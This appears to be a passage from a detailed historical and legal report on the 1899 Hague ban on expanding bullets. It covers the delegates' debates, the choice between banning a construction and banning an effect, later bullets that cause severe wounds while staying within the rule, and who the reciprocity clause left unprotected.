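The votes on automatic rifles and expanding bullets give this some support. Nine governments voted for both bans. Apart from Russia they were smaller powers, and most had backed other limits as well, so their votes need no special explanation. Another nine had been unwilling to give up automatic rifles but voted in July to ban expanding bullets. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Sweden-Norway (then a single delegation) had voted against the rifle ban, and France, Japan, Romania, Serbia and Turkey had abstained.

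These figures show that what a state would have to give up mattered, but they can't show that anyone wanted to hurt Britain. A government that sincerely disliked the wounds, but not enough to give up a useful weapon, would have voted the same way. Van Karnebeek's efforts are also evidence against a wish to hurt Britain, since a delegate who wanted it isolated is unlikely to have spent an afternoon looking for wording it could sign. The United States voted no even though it told the conference that it was satisfied with its own jacketed bullet and had no plans to use a banned one, so the loss of a weapon doesn't explain its vote.

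### Whether Britain wanted the bullets for Europe

The British refusal makes more sense as part of a longer dispute over limits on military technology. Britain had argued in 1868 that a country with a small army could not accept limits on invention, and Ardagh prepared for The Hague on the same assumption. In his memorandum for the delegation, he argued that the "perpetual see-saw of superiority works for peace", because states hesitate to fight while they are rearming. He opposed every limit on weapons in the Tsar's programme.

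Ardagh publicly defended expanding bullets by pointing to colonial wars. But the ban, like the 1868 ban, would bind its parties only in wars with each other. Britain could have signed and kept using dum-dums on the North-West Frontier and in Sudan, so a government that cared only about those campaigns had little reason to refuse. On this reading, Britain must also have wanted the bullets for use against European armies.

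Van Karnebeek put the legal point to Ardagh and to Lord Pauncefote, the head of the British delegation, on 8 July. According to Holls, Ardagh answered that the jacketed bullet could not stop "a charge of cavalry or a rush of fanatics". The mention of cavalry suggests a European enemy. Ardagh had been clearer in a memorandum of 15 June, where he doubted that the current bullet was good enough "for even civilized warfare". Without that doubt, he wrote, he would have been content to accept the restriction, since it would not have applied to "savage warfare". This is strong evidence that the prospect of a European war was the deciding consideration for him.

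The further claim that Britain set out to hide this motive is less well supported. At the conference, Ardagh talked about the Indian dum-dum and avoided the British-made Mark IV. But for the session of 21 July, the British government prepared a statement that named the Mark IV, described the cavity in its nose and defended the bullet. After the vote went against him, Pauncefote withdrew the request to put the statement in the minutes. The government then printed it in its official papers, where Holls found it.

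Britain also had reasons to refuse the ban that did not depend on a European war. Some British commentators thought it absurd to issue one kind of ammunition for colonial campaigns and another for Europe. Even a treaty that did not apply to colonial wars might turn opinion against using expanding bullets in them, which was a fair worry because Britain's ammunition was already notorious.

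## The dispute over banning a construction or banning an effect

Britain and the United States voted against the ban, although their delegates said they accepted the principle of the St Petersburg Declaration, that a weapon may disable a soldier but should not add useless suffering. They wanted a rule that banned bullets by their effect, while most other delegations wanted a text that described the forbidden bullet.

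### Five wordings

Holls records the American and British proposals. *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (Hull, 1908), a history based on the official minutes, adds the Swiss and Austro-Hungarian ones.

| Proposed by | What the text would forbid | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Künzli, Switzerland | Infantry bullets with a pierced or filed jacket tip, or with a hollow or soft-lead interior that hinders their passage through the body | Construction |
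| Gilinsky, Russia, with Mounier's amendment (adopted) | Bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, such as those with an incomplete or cut jacket | Behaviour, with examples of construction |
| Khuepach, Austria-Hungary | Bullets that cause unnecessarily cruel wounds | Effect |
| Ardagh, Britain | Bullets that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men or make their death inevitable | Effect |
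| Crozier, United States | Bullets that inflict uselessly cruel wounds, such as explosive ones, and any bullet that does more than is needed to put a man hors de combat | Effect |

The Swiss draft would have covered the bullets that General Gatacre's men filed down in Sudan. It also shows how easily a technical description can cover too much. Almost every jacketed bullet had a soft lead core, so an unfriendly reader could have accused any army in Europe of breaking the rule. The Russian draft avoided this by defining the banned bullets by what they do in the body and mentioning the jacket only as an example.

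### Ardagh's objection to technical details

When the sub-committee's text reached the full committee on 22 June, Ardagh read out a statement saying that describing details of construction would make the ban too general and lead armies to disregard it. By "too general" he meant that the ban would cover even a bullet that matched the description but did no needless harm. Britain wanted to be free to build a bullet with enough force to stop a man at once without causing useless suffering, and the text made no exception for such a bullet.

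Ardagh used measurements to support the British claim that an expanding bullet only made up for what the narrower calibre had lost. The old musket ball was 20 millimetres across and the Lee-Metford bullet only 8, so the new bullet had about a sixth of the cross-section (8² ÷ 20² = 0.16). He said that nobody had ever objected to the larger bullets on humanitarian grounds, although Sweden had tried to ban soft lead at Brussels in 1874. Armies had gone on using it without much protest.

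As part of his evidence that the full metal jacket was too weak, Ardagh said that small English bullets had hit most of the wounded men who escaped from Omdurman. But British troops there fired the hollow-pointed Mark IV, so he was probably describing the failures of an expanding bullet.

Ardagh also asked for "entire liberty" to modify the jacket or the core, but some delegates wanted to stop Britain from modifying the jacket.

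### Crozier's argument about designers

Crozier, the American captain, proposed a text in the committee on 22 June that would ban bullets by their effect. He proposed it again to the full conference on 21 July, partly because the committee's vote had made Britain and the United States look like opponents of a humane measure. The United States was satisfied with its jacketed bullet, so he could argue for his text without defending a weapon the American army wanted.

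He began with the purpose of the ban. Soldiers agreed, he said, that a bullet should put the man it hits hors de combat, so the law should allow bullets that do this and forbid any that do more.

The rest of the argument was a prediction about engineers. Smaller calibres had given armies a flatter trajectory, less recoil and lighter ammunition, and the conference had set no lower limit on calibre. Some army would probably go smaller still. Its bullets would then deliver even less shock, and its technical officers would look for a way to restore it. They would start by reading the list of prohibitions, and they would find that they could do anything except make a bullet explode, expand or flatten. Crozier gave three examples of what they might try:

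- They could cover the whole core but make a large part of the jacket so thin that it did nothing.
- They could make a bullet whose point turned aside on entering the body, so that it travelled end over end.
- They could give the bullet a shape that tore the flesh without changing form.

The thin jacket is the weakest of Crozier's examples. It does avoid the forbidden detail of construction, as he said, but a thinly jacketed bullet that flattened easily would still fall under the general description in the adopted text. The text does not cover a tumbling bullet, which can make a terrible wound while keeping its shape and its full metal jacket. Later rifle bullets largely confirmed this part of his prediction.

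Crozier then argued that the substitute might be crueller than the bullet it replaced. If an army was determined to increase the shock, he could imagine no more humane method than to have the bullet "simply increase its size in a regular manner", which the conference proposed to forbid. Suppose a 6.5-millimetre bullet spreads evenly to 8 millimetres in the body. It would then be no wider than an ordinary Lee-Metford bullet, which is legal, but it would break the ban because it expanded. An army that obeyed the ban might switch to a tumbling bullet and leave the wounded worse off.

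This step depends on a bullet that expands regularly, and Crozier did not produce one. He asked Gilinsky whether, as a military man, he would declare such a bullet impossible, but this did not show that one could be made. The Tirah campaign suggests that making one would have been difficult, because the dum-dum's effect had depended heavily on range. A bullet designed to spread just enough at one distance might spread far too much at another.

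His general conclusion doesn't depend on the example of the regular bullet. He said there is "always danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of ...", because people can usually avoid the specified details and still violate the principle. This is an argument about substitution, in the sense used earlier for AI systems, with the added claim that a badly chosen ban can push people towards a worse substitute.

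### Whether the conference had evidence against the dum-dum

Crozier also complained that the delegates were condemning a particular bullet without making a case against it. Gilinsky believed that two wars had shown that the dum-dum caused very cruel wounds, but he gave no facts. The only experiments anyone mentioned were those of Bruns at Tübingen, which Ardagh brought up in order to dispute them.

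Gilinsky and den Beer Poortugael replied that the text did not mention the dum-dum and that nobody had meant it to. Crozier refuted this by reading out den Beer Poortugael's own report, which said the Dutch government had told him to press for a formal ban on dum-dums and similar projectiles. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) quotes Crozier as saying in the proceedings that the bullet "is condemned without proof".

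He thought this was bad tactics as well as bad procedure. If other governments presented evidence against a practice, they might win over public opinion in the country concerned, but condemning it without evidence could make people there defend it out of national feeling.

The complaint is a fair description of the debate but a less convincing reason to reject the ban. Britain held much of the relevant evidence, including what army surgeons had seen on the North-West Frontier, and Ardagh himself mentioned that the government would give Parliament reports of experiments with the bullet. Britain had also adopted the dum-dum because it made worse wounds than the Mark II. The open questions were how much worse the wounds were and whether the difference was necessary.

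The two kinds of rule need evidence at different times. A government that supports a design-specific ban should have good reason beforehand to think the design causes the harm. Once the ban is in force, an accuser only has to show that the enemy used the design. Under Crozier's text, the conference could have voted without deciding anything about the dum-dum, because the ban would have covered the bullet "provided a case can be made out against it". Somebody would have had to make that case later, probably during a war.

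### The case for the majority

Holls thought the replies to Crozier were "singularly ineffective" and that nobody had tried to answer him on the merits. Holls was Crozier's colleague in the American delegation, but the two replies he describes do seem poor. One was the denial about the dum-dum, and the other was an argument about the order of voting.

Delegates had made a better reply in committee on 22 June. Hull reports that members of several delegations found the British and American texts too vague and general to be effective, and even vaguer than the St Petersburg Declaration. Hull gives no further reasoning, but much in the rest of the debate supports the objection.

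The delegates did not agree on what it meant to put a man hors de combat. Den Beer Poortugael thought it was enough to make a soldier unfit for service for a time, while Ardagh wanted a bullet that would stop a charging man on the spot. A bullet that left a small clean hole in a soldier's arm, so that he could still walk to a field hospital, would meet the Dutch standard but not the British one. Versions of the amendment's text also differ on this point. Holls's version forbids a bullet that "exceeds the limit necessary for placing a man hors de combat". Hull's version has "immediately hors de combat", which would permit a much more destructive bullet.

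Armies also drew different conclusions from similar wars. The Dutch were fighting colonial campaigns too, and van Karnebeek told the British on 8 July that Dutch troops were quite satisfied with the full metal jacket. They valued it because it could penetrate jungle and stockades to reach the enemies sheltering behind them. If two colonial armies could disagree about whether a soldier needed an expanding bullet, each would have reached its own answer under a rule based on necessity.

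Britain had already written the defence it would have used under an effect-based ban. The statement that Pauncefote withdrew on 21 July explained that a committee had recommended two bullets and that the government had rejected the one that caused more severe wounds. It said the government had chosen the Mark IV because it had the minimum destructive effect necessary, and so could not admit that the bullet caused unnecessary suffering. By this reasoning, an army could justify any bullet by showing that it had considered a worse one. Ardagh told van Karnebeek that Britain was prepared to accept any of four effect-based texts: the Austro-Hungarian, the American, his own, or the language of St Petersburg. Since Britain still meant to use expanding bullets, it evidently expected all four to leave it free to do so.

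Crozier's text, on the other hand, might have forbidden too much if taken literally. The surgeon Alexander Ogston, whom Chas quotes, argued that a bullet's speed and weight are its main destructive forces and that every modern bullet could cause horrifying wounds. La Garde's finding that even jacketed bullets did "explosive" damage at short range supports him. That is more damage than it takes to put most soldiers out of the fight. But no government was going to give up its standard rifle ammunition, so armies would have had to interpret the limit loosely for jacketed bullets, and they could then have done the same for others.

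It was also unclear whose suffering should count. Chas describes an argument by two British writers, Hamilton and Barker, that the expanding bullet was more merciful because it injured only one man, whereas a jacketed bullet might pass through two or three and badly injure a fourth. An effect-based rule would have to specify whether to measure harm per wound or per shot.

Crozier answered the charge of vagueness by saying that his text was "much the more restrictive of the two", because it covered every cruel bullet while the committee's applied the principle to only one kind. He was right that his text covered more bullets, but it would have settled fewer disputes. Bruns and Ogston, both experienced surgeons who could test bullets on corpses, had been unable to agree about a single bullet. Under the adopted text, a soldier who picked up an enemy cartridge and found bare lead at the tip had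 at least strong grounds for an accusation.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists would call the clause about the jacket a rule and Crozier's amendment a standard. In their vocabulary, what this report has so far called an effect-based rule is usually a standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. Under the rule, lawmakers decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives, while under the standard a court decides after a crash.

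Deciding in advance takes work, and the result will sometimes be wrong. A driver can be dangerous at 45 on ice and harmless at 60 on an empty road. Suppose a precise rule costs D more to draft than a standard. Each time somebody applies it, it saves an amount s in argument and uncertainty, but it also produces some wrong answers that a good judge would have avoided, at an average cost of m. Over n applications, precision is worth its cost when

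n(s − m) > D.

A precise rule therefore works better when the same question comes up often and the drafters already know which feature matters, which is harder to know for AI systems. It also helps when people need to know what is allowed before they act, as an arms factory does before it makes several million cartridges. Judging cases afterwards works better when they are rare or very different, or when technology changes faster than anyone can revise the text, but it requires a judge whom both sides will accept.

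In 1899 D was small, because the delegates had a specific bullet in mind and could describe its jacket in a few words. The saving, s, was large because the Hague declaration created no court and no inspectors. Under a standard, each army would have judged its own bullets, and its enemies would have disputed the answer in the middle of a war. This reason does not apply to a speed limit, because national courts gradually make the standard of careless driving more precise by deciding cases, and drivers learn what counts as careless.

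Crozier's argument was about how often a ban on one construction would permit or prohibit the wrong bullets. Such errors would be rare while armies were choosing between the full metal jacket and the dum-dum, and more common as designers found other ways to increase the shock. I think the majority had the better case for the bullets of 1899, and Crozier for the ones that came later.

The conference adopted both kinds of provision, but in separate treaties. Its regulations on land warfare prohibited weapons that cause superfluous injury, a standard much like Crozier's. The declaration on bullets had no general clause that could cover a cruel design nobody had thought of.

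### Why the amendment never came to a vote

Crozier lost a dispute over the order of voting before the conference could vote on the substance of his amendment. In American assemblies, members vote first on an amendment and then on the main text, amended or not. Crozier explained that these two votes would put every delegation's opinion on record. The conference usually voted first on the most far-reaching proposal, and if that passed, the others lapsed, which Crozier admitted was quicker.

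According to Hull, Crozier's opponents also argued that his text was a new proposition rather than an amendment, so it had to be considered later. Their objection had some merit, since his text would have replaced the committee's sentence and changed the basis of the ban. The conference sided with them by 17 votes to 8, passed the committee's text, and never returned to Crozier's.

The eight delegations that wanted to vote on the American text first were the United States, Britain, Portugal, Belgium, China, Denmark, Greece and Serbia. The last five then voted for the ban, so wanting to vote on Crozier's text first did not necessarily mean opposing the majority. Even if all eight had supported his wording, he would have needed five more votes for a majority of the 25 delegations taking part.

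Crozier warned the conference that a divided vote would destroy the value of its decision and that delegates who insisted on their text would end up with nothing. He was too pessimistic, since Britain accepted the text unchanged eight years later.

### The attempt to reopen the text in 1907

At the second Hague conference, in July 1907, General George B. Davis of the United States proposed Crozier's formula again, and this time it certainly included the word "immediately". When the subject came up in a sub-committee on 7 August, the chairman, Auguste Beernaert, who had also chaired the military sub-committee in 1899, ruled discussion out of order. He said that the declaration had no expiry date and that no party had given the year's notice required to leave it. The conference programme did not mention any change to it either. Nobody objected, and Britain and Portugal announced that they would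 join the declaration.

Davis protested in the full committee later that month. He found it hard to understand how the chairman could say that nobody had asked for a revision when the United States had submitted one in writing. He also pointed out that, under the interpretation recorded in the minutes, only a state that had given notice to leave the declaration could propose changing it. The United States could not give such notice because it had never signed.

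Beernaert replied that the matter was closed. He added that the 1899 conference had unanimously rejected the same proposal and that Crozier had then signed the declaration. Hull notes that the official record contradicts both statements. Higgins (1909), in *The Hague Peace Conferences*, confirms that the chairman allowed no discussion and that the United States was the only state from the first conference that had still not signed.

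The five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons had expired by 1907 and its renewal was on the programme, so governments had to reconsider it. By contrast, the ban on expanding bullets had no time limit and no procedure for amendment, even though Crozier's main objection to it was that bullet design would change.

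## How later bullets caused severe wounds without breaking the rule

Rifle calibres kept shrinking after 1899, as Crozier had predicted, and armies later issued bullets much like two of the substitutes he had warned about. Some had thin jackets and broke up, and others turned over in the body. Whether anyone was trying to get round the ban is less clear, because most of the changes also made bullets fly further or weigh less.

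### Why pointed bullets turn over

By 1910 France, Germany, Britain, the United States and others had replaced round-nosed bullets with pointed ones to improve range and accuracy, according to W. Hays Parks's *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition* (2010). Germany's bullet of 1905 weighed a third less than its predecessor, left the muzzle at 2,880 feet per second instead of 2,093, and carried 3,800 yards instead of 2,700. Parks reviewed new ammunition as a lawyer for the American military and negotiated for the United States on the subject, so he knew the field well but was not neutral.

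A pointed bullet has its centre of mass towards the rear. If it tilts slightly in flight, the pressure on its nose pushes it further over. In air, the spin from the rifling prevents this. In the standard theory of spinning projectiles, stability is proportional to

p² / ρ,

where p is the rate of spin and ρ is the density of whatever the bullet is passing through. With the right scaling, a bullet needs a value above 1 to keep flying point first. Suppose it has 1.5 in air. Flesh is more than 800 times as dense, so on entry the value drops below 0.002, and the bullet would have to spin over twenty times as fast to stay steady. Instead it turns sideways (ballistics experts call this yaw) and usually ends up travelling base first, with the heavy end in front.

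A wound's severity depends on how soon the bullet turns. Martin Fackler, a surgeon who ran the US Army's wound ballistics laboratory, measured this for many bullets. His *Military rifle bullet wound patterns* reports that round-nosed bullets of Crozier's time went 50 centimetres or more before turning much, and few paths through a human body are that long. A modern bullet travelling sideways can cut a track more than three times as wide as one travelling point first. It also throws the surrounding tissue further outwards, just as a diver who lands flat makes a bigger splash.

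Parks objects to the word "tumble" because the bullet normally makes only half a turn, but half a turn is enough to cause the damage.

### The British Mark VII

Britain's pointed .303 bullet, the Mark VII of 1910, had a core of aluminium in front and lead behind. The light nose moved the centre of mass even further back. Andrew reports that when British testers fired it into freshly killed sheep and horses in 1911, 63 per cent of the bullets turned over. After treating men shot by British troops in 1914, the German surgeon Stargardt wrote that the ordinary British bullet made wounds exactly like those of the dum-dum. Another German surgeon disputed this, according to Garibian.

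Garibian quotes the historian Joanna Bourke, who thinks the British developed bullets that were as devastating as the dum-dum and kept to the "letter but not the spirit" of the law. Andrew's account gives this some support, because he describes the earlier round-nosed bullet as a stopgap until Britain could make a more effective one that complied with the ban.

But the aluminium also has a technical explanation. The cartridge history *303 inch cordite ball mark vi to viiiz* says the designers wanted the longest possible bullet for its weight, to keep it stable at long range. The Western Front Association's *The .303 Cartridge* likewise says the aluminium gave "length without weight". In Hansard (1911), a member of Parliament asked whether the aluminium made the bullet *less* able to stop a man than foreign bullets with all-lead cores. The war secretary, Haldane, answered that the results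 so far gave no reason to think so.

In *303 MkVII Aluminium Tip Myth or Reality*, the collector JW251 searched the records of the army's Small Arms Committee and found no explicit statement that the aluminium was meant to make the bullet turn over. This is weak evidence against deliberate evasion, since the post is anonymous and a committee might not have written such an aim down. Still, the case for deliberate evasion rests mostly on the result. The army knew by 1911 that the bullet often turned over and kept it as its standard round.

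Germany went further during the First World War and claimed that Britain had designed the bullet so that soldiers could snap off its nose and turn it into a dum-dum. Andrew has broken the tip off in a hole in the rifle's action, so a soldier could have done it. But the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online finds no substance in the claim that Britain designed the bullet for this purpose.

### Small bullets that break apart

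In the 1960s the United States adopted the M16 rifle, which fired a 5.56 mm bullet called the M193. A smaller cartridge let a soldier carry more ammunition and reduced recoil. The bullet weighed only 3.6 grams but left the muzzle at 943 metres per second, and surgeons in Vietnam saw large wounds they could not explain.

Fackler found the cause by firing bullets into gelatin blocks he had calibrated against living animal tissue. *Missile-Caused Wounds* (Fackler, 1987) explains that the M193 travels point first for about 12 centimetres, doing little damage. Then it turns sideways, flattens, and breaks at the groove around its middle. The front stays in one piece, while the rear breaks into fragments that fly up to 7 centimetres out from the bullet's path. These fragments perforate the tissue just before the splash stretches it, so pieces of muscle tear away instead of springing back.

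The bullet has to be moving fast to break up, and it loses speed with distance. At 80 metres it only broke in half, and beyond 180 metres it flattened somewhat but did not break. (Fackler's later article gives 100 and 200 metres.) Another laboratory confirmed the tendency to break up in tests with a denser gelatin, reported in *Comparison of the terminal ballistics of full metal jacket 7.62-mm M80 (NATO)* (1988).

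All the bullets in this table have full metal jackets. The distances are Fackler's averages.

| Bullet | Distance before turning | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet AK-47, 7.62 mm | 26 cm | Stays whole |
| Yugoslav bullet for the same rifle | 9 cm | Flattens somewhat |
| Soviet AK-74, 5.45 mm | 7 cm | Stays whole |
| American M193, 5.56 mm | 12 cm | Breaks up at short range |
| American 7.62 mm NATO | 16 cm | Stays whole |
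| West German 7.62 mm NATO | 8 cm | Breaks up |

The last two rows are versions of the same NATO cartridge. The American jacket was copper and about 0.8 millimetres thick near the groove, while the German one was copper-plated steel and about 0.6 millimetres thick. Fackler attributed the German bullet's permanent cavity, about 11 centimetres across, to this difference, and he expected most abdominal wounds from that bullet to be fatal. Neither NATO's design standards nor the Hague declaration specified the jacket's material or thickness.

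Fackler also fired, in the M16 cartridge, a 5.56 mm soft-point bullet designed to deform and fragment as much as possible. It did about the same amount and type of damage as the legal M193, but nearer the surface. At short range, then, the ban could affect the depth of the worst damage more than its size.

Depth still matters a lot to a soldier shot in the arm or leg. A 7.62 mm soft-point bullet going through an average thigh could leave an exit wound up to 13 centimetres wide, with much of the tissue gone, while the American jacketed version would most likely leave one no wider than 2 centimetres. But the AK-74 bullet turns early enough to split the skin of a thigh by 9 to 13 centimetres. Fackler thought such splits bled little and healed well, so they are probably less serious than a hole of the same width with tissue missing.

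### Evasion or side effect

Designers almost certainly adopted the pointed nose to increase range. The motive for the M193 is less clear. Weight and recoil were good reasons to want a small bullet, but Colt, which sold the rifle, advertised that the bullet's "tumbling action" made it more effective. Parks calls Colt's claims exaggerated and blames them for much of the later controversy, but they do show that at least one company thought tumbling was a selling point.

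The journal article *High velocity missile wounding using military projectiles* calls the jacket of the German 7.62 mm bullet "deliberately thin", but manufacturers choose the thickness of every jacket, so the choice alone doesn't show whether they wanted a worse wound. The German army's manual on the law of war suggests ignorance more than evasion. According to Parks in the Small Arms Defense Journal, in 1992 the manual prohibited bullets that deform in the body or turn over early, although Germany's own rifle bullet did both. When Parks pointed this out, the manual's author admitted not having known it or consulted the army's ammunition specialists.

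Germany replaced that bullet in the early 1990s to cut harmful emissions. German testers saw no fragments from the new one at 25 and 50 metres, but it broke up when Americans fired it into gelatin at 10 metres in 2012.

The British version of the later 5.56 mm NATO bullet makes it harder to defend fragmentation as only a side effect. According to Parks, it has a thicker jacket than its NATO counterparts and hardly breaks up. So an army can remove most of the fragmentation and keep a small, fast bullet, much as it could close the jacket of a dum-dum. Parks thinks this makes the bullet too ineffective, because he says British soldiers had to shoot an enemy ten or more times to stop him from being a threat. He gives no figures for how often this happened. But if he is right, armies that keep the thinner jacket get a military benefit from the larger wound, as Britain said it did from the dum-dum.

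### A target bullet that looked illegal

The opposite error concerns the MatchKing, a bullet the American company Sierra introduced in the 1950s for shooting competitions. Sierra inserts the lead through the front of the jacket, then shapes the nose around it. This makes the bullets more uniform than ordinary military ones but leaves a hole in the tip less than 0.03 inches (0.8 mm) wide. Sierra called the bullet a hollow point and advised people not to hunt with it.

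In September 1980 the US Army's shooting team asked whether it could use the MatchKing in competitions. Parks examined the bullet, approved it a week later, and described it as "open tip" to avoid confusion. The boxes were marked "not for combat use". Five years later Fackler fired the bullet into gelatin. It behaved so much like the ordinary American 7.62 mm bullet that he suggested enlarging the hole in its tip to improve its effect, but the army declined.

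That same year, army lawyers cleared the original design for snipers. *Military Sniper Combat Use of Open Tip Match Ammunition* (Parks, 2012) dates the decision to 25 September. The decision was not widely known. In 1988 the navy bought 280,000 MatchKings with specially closed tips, hoping that this would make them legal in combat. As late as 2006, a contractor in Iraq read the old warning on a box and refused to give the ammunition to a sniper. The sniper asked a military lawyer for help, but the lawyer sided with the contractor.

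These mistakes mattered because Army tests had found the MatchKing 36 per cent more accurate at 300 metres than the bullet it replaced, and Parks points out in the Small Arms Defense Journal that a more accurate sniper is less likely to hit a civilian.

The declaration's wording doesn't settle whether the MatchKing is banned, because the bullet has an incomplete jacket but does not expand easily. A ban on every incomplete jacket would cover much of the world's standard ammunition, since many full metal jacket bullets also leave lead bare at the base. In practice, people looked at the bullet's tip rather than its base.

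Parks concludes that lawyers should judge a bullet by its purpose and its behaviour in the target, not by its appearance. Yet his own office had to return to examining construction. In 2003 it approved a 6.8 mm cartridge after good test results, then asked the FBI's ballistics laboratory to cut open some production bullets. They had a deep cavity that the test samples lacked, so the office withdrew its approval. It has had every new bullet cut open since. Firing tests cover only the bullets fired, and examining construction is a way to check that the factory is still making the same bullet.

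### The Mk 318 and the M855A1

Two American 5.56 mm bullets from 2010 are harder to classify. One, the Mk 318, has an open tip, with lead in the front and solid copper behind. When it hits the target, the front tends to break up while the copper keeps going. US Special Operations Command had asked in 2006 for a bullet that could go through car windows and doors when fired from a short rifle and would behave more consistently in the body. Both it and the Marine Corps adopted the Mk 318. Parks reports that another government's legal review was also favourable, and he treats the bullet's acceptance as further guidance on what the 1899 text allows.

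The US Army's M855A1 has a steel point sticking out of a copper jacket, with a copper core behind it. Its tip is exposed like the dum-dum's, but steel does not flatten in flesh. That avoids the objection to bullets that flatten at the nose, but it does not determine how severe the wound is, because the jacket and core can still break up. The army wanted this breakup to depend less on the angle at which the bullet struck. American policy has required lawyers to review all new ammunition since 1974, so the M855A1 also had to pass legal review.

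Crozier's description of officers working with the prohibitions in front of them fits these bullets better than it fits the pointed bullets of the 1900s. The designers of the newer bullets cared about how they behaved in the body and knew that lawyers would check the result. This is different from hiding a forbidden bullet, and the Mk 318 also had to penetrate glass and metal. But a legal review can keep designers within a rule and still lead them close to its limit.

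### Proposals to regulate the wound itself

Governments and the Red Cross have tried several times to fix the problem by measuring effects. Sweden made the first attempt at the 1978–1980 UN conference that produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Sweden proposed a protocol on small-calibre weapons to update the 1899 ban, aimed mainly at the M16. Parks recalls that only two Swedes and three Americans attended the working group. In 1979 the conference passed a resolution that called for more research and asked governments to avoid needlessly increasing the injuries from such weapons, but the conference adopted no binding limit.

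The Belgian company FN then said that its new bullet, the SS109, respected the UN's humanitarian recommendations. NATO had just chosen the SS109 as its standard 5.56 mm design. Fackler found that the SS109 made much the same wounds as the M193.

Switzerland tried next, in August 1994, with a draft protocol that Prokosch's *The Swiss draft Protocol on Small-Calibre Weapon Systems* (1995) describes as updating the dum-dum ban. It followed this with a UN working paper, *Protocol on Wound Ballistics Regulations for Small Calibre Weapons and Ammunition* (2000). According to Parks's *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms* (2001), the Swiss by then wanted to judge a bullet by how far it travelled in soft tissue before turning, and to set up an international testing centre at Thun.

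The United States objected that the distance a bullet travels before turning varies from shot to shot. American 5.56 mm bullets turn after 11 or 12 centimetres on average, but about 15 per cent turn noticeably sooner, and Parks accused the Swiss of treating those early turns as typical. Fackler had similarly warned that a tester with a 15-centimetre block and a free choice of photographs could "prove" almost anything about a bullet.

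This is a good objection to judging a bullet by a few shots, but a tester can fire more. Fackler's figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 3 centimetres for such a bullet. The average of 30 shots would then have a standard error of about 0.5 centimetres (3 ÷ √30), which is precise enough to distinguish a bullet that turns at 8 centimetres on average from one that turns at 12.

Choosing the limit is harder. In Fackler's table, the AK-74 bullet turns at 7 centimetres and stays whole, while the M193 bullet turns at 12 and breaks up. A minimum of 10 centimetres would ban the AK-74 bullet and allow the M193, even though its fragments remove tissue. The test would need to measure damage as well as distance, and states would have to agree on how much damage was too much. Parks also objected to soap blocks, which preserve the temporary cavity and can make a wound look larger than it is.

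The Red Cross used data on patients instead of gelatin tests. Coupland (1996), in *The Effect of Weapons*, drew on a database of more than 17,000 wounded people to argue for defining superfluous injury by its medical effects. The Red Cross developed this into the SIrUS Project, whose criteria included a hospital death rate above 5 per cent. That rate depends partly on the hospital, since better care lowers it whatever the bullet. Military, medical and legal experts condemned the project at meetings in 1999 and 2001, according to Parks, and the Red Cross dropped it.

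Parks attributes most of these efforts to hidden motives. He says Sweden was hostile to the Vietnam War and had its own rifle to sell, and Switzerland wanted to save an expensive shooting range at Thun from closure. These motives may have played a part. But Swiss diplomats also pressed for tighter controls on cluster bombs at the same 2001 conference, as Swissinfo's *Swiss take aim at "dum-dum" bullets* reported, which the shooting range does not explain. Parks is also careless about the motives behind the 1899 ban. He says it expressed German opposition to a Boer War "then in progress", but that war began in October, after the conference had ended.

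A simpler explanation is that the proposals could have banned ammunition that powerful armies already used. Parks says the Swiss test might have ruled out the AK-74 bullet, and that Swiss representatives told the French their 5.56 mm bullet would fail it. Either Russia or France could have blocked a new protocol because it needed consensus, whereas the majority in 1899 had not needed Britain's consent.

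### Two readings of the same gap

Obeying the 1899 text no longer always achieves its purpose, so Coupland and Loye want the law to take account of ballistics and weapons' effects on health as well as the treaty's wording. Finabel raises a similar question about bullets that cause equally severe wounds by other technical means.

Parks thinks the law has worked. He reads the declaration as covering only bullets designed to expand easily at every distance, and he says governments knew that jacketed bullets could turn and break but repeatedly declined to extend the ban to them. He thinks a reviewer should weigh the wound against the bullet's range, accuracy, reliability and purpose. He cites a 2001 speech by the British lawyer Christopher Greenwood, who argued that a worse injury to a soldier need not count as unnecessary if the weapon better protects civilians.

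Parks's point about government practice is strong, but "at every distance" is not in the declaration. The dum-dum itself might not meet that condition, because its special effect faded with range. Parks also relies on gelatin tests that show the MatchKing is harmless but resists those that show the M193 is not. He can defend this by saying that the treaty bans expansion, not fragmentation. Coupland and Loye could accept that reading and still object to the wounds that fragmentation causes.

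## Who was bound, who complied and what the law says today

The 1899 declaration protects fewer soldiers than its main sentence suggests, because a reciprocity clause limits the wars it covers. In the English translation that the UK government printed in 1907, the declaration binds the parties only in wars among themselves, and it stops binding them once a state that has not joined the declaration enters the war on either side.

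### Whom the reciprocity clause left out

The first half of the clause let a party fire expanding bullets at the soldiers of any state that had not joined, at rebels in its own territory, and at peoples it was trying to colonise. By Parks's count in the Small Arms Defense Journal, only 26 of the 59 sovereign states then in existence attended the conference. The rest could join by writing to the Dutch government. Ethiopia did so on 9 August 1935, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and Italy, a party since 1900, invaded less than two months later. Only recognised governments could become parties, so the peoples of India's North-West Frontier, who were the first to be wounded by dum-dum bullets, could not join.

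The second half of the clause could leave even the parties' own soldiers unprotected. Suppose France and Germany, which both joined in 1900, are at war, and the United States, which never joined, enters on the French side. Read literally, the clause now lets French and German soldiers fire expanding bullets at each other, although nothing has changed between their two governments. Its purpose is obvious, since without it German troops might face American expanding bullets with no right to use their own. But it also meant that one new ally from outside the agreement, however small, could end the ban for everyone in the war.

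Parks reads even more reciprocity into the text. He takes "abstain" in the English version to mean that each government promised not to use the bullets only as long as its enemy also held back. This reading relies heavily on a translation. In the authentic French, the parties *s'interdisent l'emploi* (forbid themselves the use), which is at least as strong as "prohibit". The clause also lists the circumstances in which the promise does not apply, and an enemy's breach is not among them. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because the general law of war at the time gave armies some right to retaliate.

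### British conduct from 1899 to 1907

Britain was free to use expanding bullets when the Boer War began in October 1899. It had refused to sign the declaration, which did not come into force for any country until 4 September 1900, and neither Boer republic ever joined. The War Office nevertheless recalled its expanding bullets from South Africa and went back to jacketed ones. Chas reports that the *Daily Mail* praised the government for the recall, and that almost no British newspaper defended the expanding bullet during the war, although the press had earlier defended Britain's right to use it.

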